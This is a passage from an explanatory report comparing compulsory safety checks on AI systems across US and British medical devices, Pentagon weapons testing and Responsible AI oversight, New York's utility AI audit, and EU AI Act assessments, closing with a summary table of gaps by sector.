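A later study gives weaker support for this link. Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. At any given time, a device with missing information about clinical studies was an estimated 1.39 times as likely to face its first recall as one with published studies. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible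 with no effect or with one as large as Lee and colleagues found. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls, a slightly stronger claim than the interval supports.

Ren and colleagues also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use were about three times as likely to be recalled, though the interval around this estimate again just includes no effect.

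Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because somebody has to notice a fault first. Suppose two products each make a dangerous error once in 10,000 scans. One reads a million scans a year and makes 100 such errors, while the other reads 20,000 and makes two. The first product's maker is far more likely to receive complaints and issue a recall, although its product is no worse. This could help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues offer another explanation, that investors push such companies to launch too soon.

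Recalls also vary in seriousness, and a fault that affects several devices can produce several recall events. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that companies made without calling them recalls. Epic's first sepsis model would not have appeared in either study because it was not a cleared device. A reviewer should therefore search the recall records for a product's known faults, but finding none may only mean that nobody has been checking for them.

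### Britain's proposed changes

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that their lowest-risk devices meet the rules, but an outside body must assess higher-risk devices. In September 2025 the agency set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on changes.

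HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 people and organisations who answered the commission's call for evidence thought the current rules were insufficient. People who are unhappy with the rules may have been more likely to respond. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission concluded that the current approach mostly suits products that stay the same and that a regulator can assess once, while AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to another.

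The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones:

- New AI models would first get a restricted authorisation, which the commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates. They would work under close supervision until they had shown that they were safe in real use.
- Monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in use, along the lines of the checks for drift that a hospital can already make.
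- Anyone could look up the safety record of a particular device, including any incidents.
- The MHRA would get stronger powers to act against unsafe products.

The commission also wants the MHRA to tell manufacturers how to take account of users when they design and test a device. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). HSSIB has begun investigating software that listens to consultations, which it says carries risks that people do not yet fully understand.

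None of this is law. The commission is advisory and has no statutory powers, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) states that a response from across government will follow separately. The staged authorisation doesn't exist yet, so no supplier can claim to have passed it. Even if ministers accept every recommendation, somebody will have to do the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills.

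A hospital can adopt some of the ideas now. For example, its purchase contract could require a supervised first stage, with full payment due only after the system has met agreed targets on the hospital's own patients.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

In the US, the main compulsory check on weapons is operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. By law, a major weapon programme can't go into full production until it has completed such a test. The army, navy and air force run the tests themselves. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the test plans and reports the results to Congress.

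In 1983, Congress responded to problems with the Army's Bradley armoured vehicle by creating the office, which gains nothing if a weapon passes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), the Army did not fully develop a test programme until the vehicle's design was far along. The Bradley then failed to meet requirements for its weight, its performance in water and the number of soldiers it could carry.

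In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts, which he expected to save about $300 million a year. He said an internal review had found work that was redundant or not required by law, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon also argued that the armed services deserved more trust to run their own tests. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the order ended contractors' support within seven days and cut the authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled.

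Former officials disagreed about how much the office needed to do. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its work had expanded over the years and that some reduction might make sense, though he valued its reports and its engineers. William LaPlante, the former head of weapons buying, said the Pentagon needed an independent view because the people who build or manage a weapon may not admit that they tested it badly. He also expected the need for expert testers to grow as weapons used more AI. Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, summed up the motive for the reduction as "No testers, no failures" and predicted that the office would fail at its mission.

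The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its June report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the remaining staff had more programmes to oversee, programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. Staff told GAO that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route called the middle tier. When a support contract stopped, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months.

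These warnings come from people whose own office had lost jobs, and GAO's findings include no example of a weapon that reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. But such a fault could take years to appear, and the staffing figures aren't a matter of opinion. GAO's breakdown by type of work lists 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to four, then recovered only to five.

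The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. If it still oversaw 173 in January 2026, it had about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post, up from 3.0 before the cuts. A reviewer can ask whether the office still oversees a system and, if not, who approved its test plan.

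### Oversight of other military AI

Much military AI is software that doesn't count as a major weapon programme. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. They include Maven, the software that reportedly had a role in the Minab strike. The department's main safeguard for such systems is an internal policy called Responsible AI, which covers testing, monitoring and lawful use. A central AI office sets the policy, and each part of the department carries it out.

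The central office isn't independent in the way the test office is, because it is also responsible for getting AI into use across the department. It would be judging the safety of work it is supposed to speed up. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the central office down a level, to report to the head of research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

As of February 2026, the office had also filled only three of its ten authorised posts for Responsible AI, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to the GAO report, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials said they had other priorities. Four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had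 during that time. The council still had no charter setting out who was responsible for what.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said none of their project's requirements matched the principles of Responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The answers suggest that some project teams treat the policy as optional, though ten chosen projects can't show how common this is among the 378 projects. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define how the council works and to address the staff shortage.

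The department wants to move faster, and its January 2026 AI strategy calls for the latest models to be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release. According to GAO, the strategy also calls for models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military use.

Many outside reviews take longer than thirty days, so the reviewer would have to prepare before the model came out. A team with security clearances, a private set of test cases and results from the previous version could rerun the main tests within a week or two. The team could not show that a serious failure was rare, and it would have little time to observe how troops worked with the new model. A commander who has to meet the deadline could limit the new model to low-risk tasks, such as summarising documents, and keep using the old one for target lists until the review is complete.

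### New York's audit and federal guidance

US utilities face many safety rules, but few concern AI. New York's utility regulator has gone further than most. It launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electricity companies on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

New York utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and whether each system is traditional machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, in mid-November. Officials were concerned about privacy and about models generating false information. National Grid, one of the largest companies involved, said it would provide the required information and pointed to its existing policies on customer data.

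Although people call this an audit, it begins with companies listing the AI systems they use. A utility could file a complete and honest list without anyone testing any of the systems on it. A list could also leave out AI inside another product, such as an alarm system that a supplier updated. A reviewer can compare the list with purchase records and ask control-room staff which tools they use.

Other states ask less of utilities than New York, which ordered its companies to report. In March 2026 a member of Arizona's regulator opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) requests that electricity, gas and larger water companies take part.

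Federal guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and the advice that CISA and its foreign partners published in December 2025. A client can still make particular recommendations binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract.

Some federal rules apply to utilities whether or not they use AI. Large power companies must meet cybersecurity standards, and water companies must keep chlorine within the legal limit. But a utility can comply with these rules and still have failures that matter. The chlorine limit of 4 milligrams per litre is a yearly average. If a faulty model kept the level at 5 for one week and it was 1 for the rest of the year, the average would be about 1.1, and the plant would comply.

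### Where the EU requires an outside body

The EU AI Act covers both medicine and infrastructure, with different checks for each. Its main duties fall on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, who must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.

One group of high-risk systems is AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. If the product law requires an assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, the AI must be assessed this way too. The requirement covers all medical devices above the lowest risk class, which includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. National authorities approve and supervise notified bodies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar arrangement before the experiment, so a buyer should read the assessment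 rather than rely on the certificate.

The other group consists of systems for certain sensitive purposes, including critical infrastructure. In infrastructure, it covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in important digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Roughly, a safety component is a part that protects people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The supplier of such a system can do the assessment itself. It checks its quality-management system, compares its technical records with the law's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match those records. It then signs a declaration. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, some of which need assessment by a notified body.

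A company could therefore sell a water plant in the EU a chlorine-control model that no outsider has run. Authorities can demand the company's records later, but by then the model may have been in use for months. The plant can ask for the same records before it buys, and have its own reviewer repeat some of the tests.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for sensitive purposes apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that critical infrastructure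 falls under the earlier date. A supplier that calls its product "AI Act compliant" in 2026 is describing its own preparations for rules that don't apply yet. The medical-device law, including its outside assessments, already applies.

Privacy law can make it hard for reviewers to use information such as patients' ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which may help reviewers sooner than the other changes.

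The act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on how a system is used, not who makes it, so a model that a hospital buys is not exempt just because an army also uses it. Any compulsory check on purely military systems has to come from national rules or international law.

### Compulsory checks by sector

| Sector | Compulsory check | Who does it | Main gap |
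|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | FDA clearance, usually by similarity to an existing device | FDA staff, using the manufacturer's evidence | Seldom shows whether patients do better |
| US decision-support and note-writing software outside the device rules | No FDA clearance | Nobody, unless the hospital does it | A dangerous fault can reach patients without any outside check |
| British medical devices | Assessment before sale | An outside body, or the manufacturer for the lowest-risk devices | The commission's plans for staged approval and continuous monitoring are not law |
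| Major US weapons | Operational test before full production | The armed services, overseen by the Pentagon's test office | The office has fewer staff, and some programmes may avoid tests |
| Other US military AI | Internal Responsible AI policy | Each part of the department, with guidance from the central AI office | Uneven use, and no independent overseer |
| New York utilities | Report on AI use twice a year | The utilities themselves | Lists systems without testing them |
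| EU medical devices | Outside assessment for all but the lowest-risk class | A notified body that the manufacturer chooses and pays | The AI Act's extra duties start in August 2028 |
| EU critical infrastructure | Assessment under the AI Act from December 2027 | The supplier | No outsider has to test the system |
| EU military AI | None under the AI Act | Depends on the country | The act exempts purely military systems |
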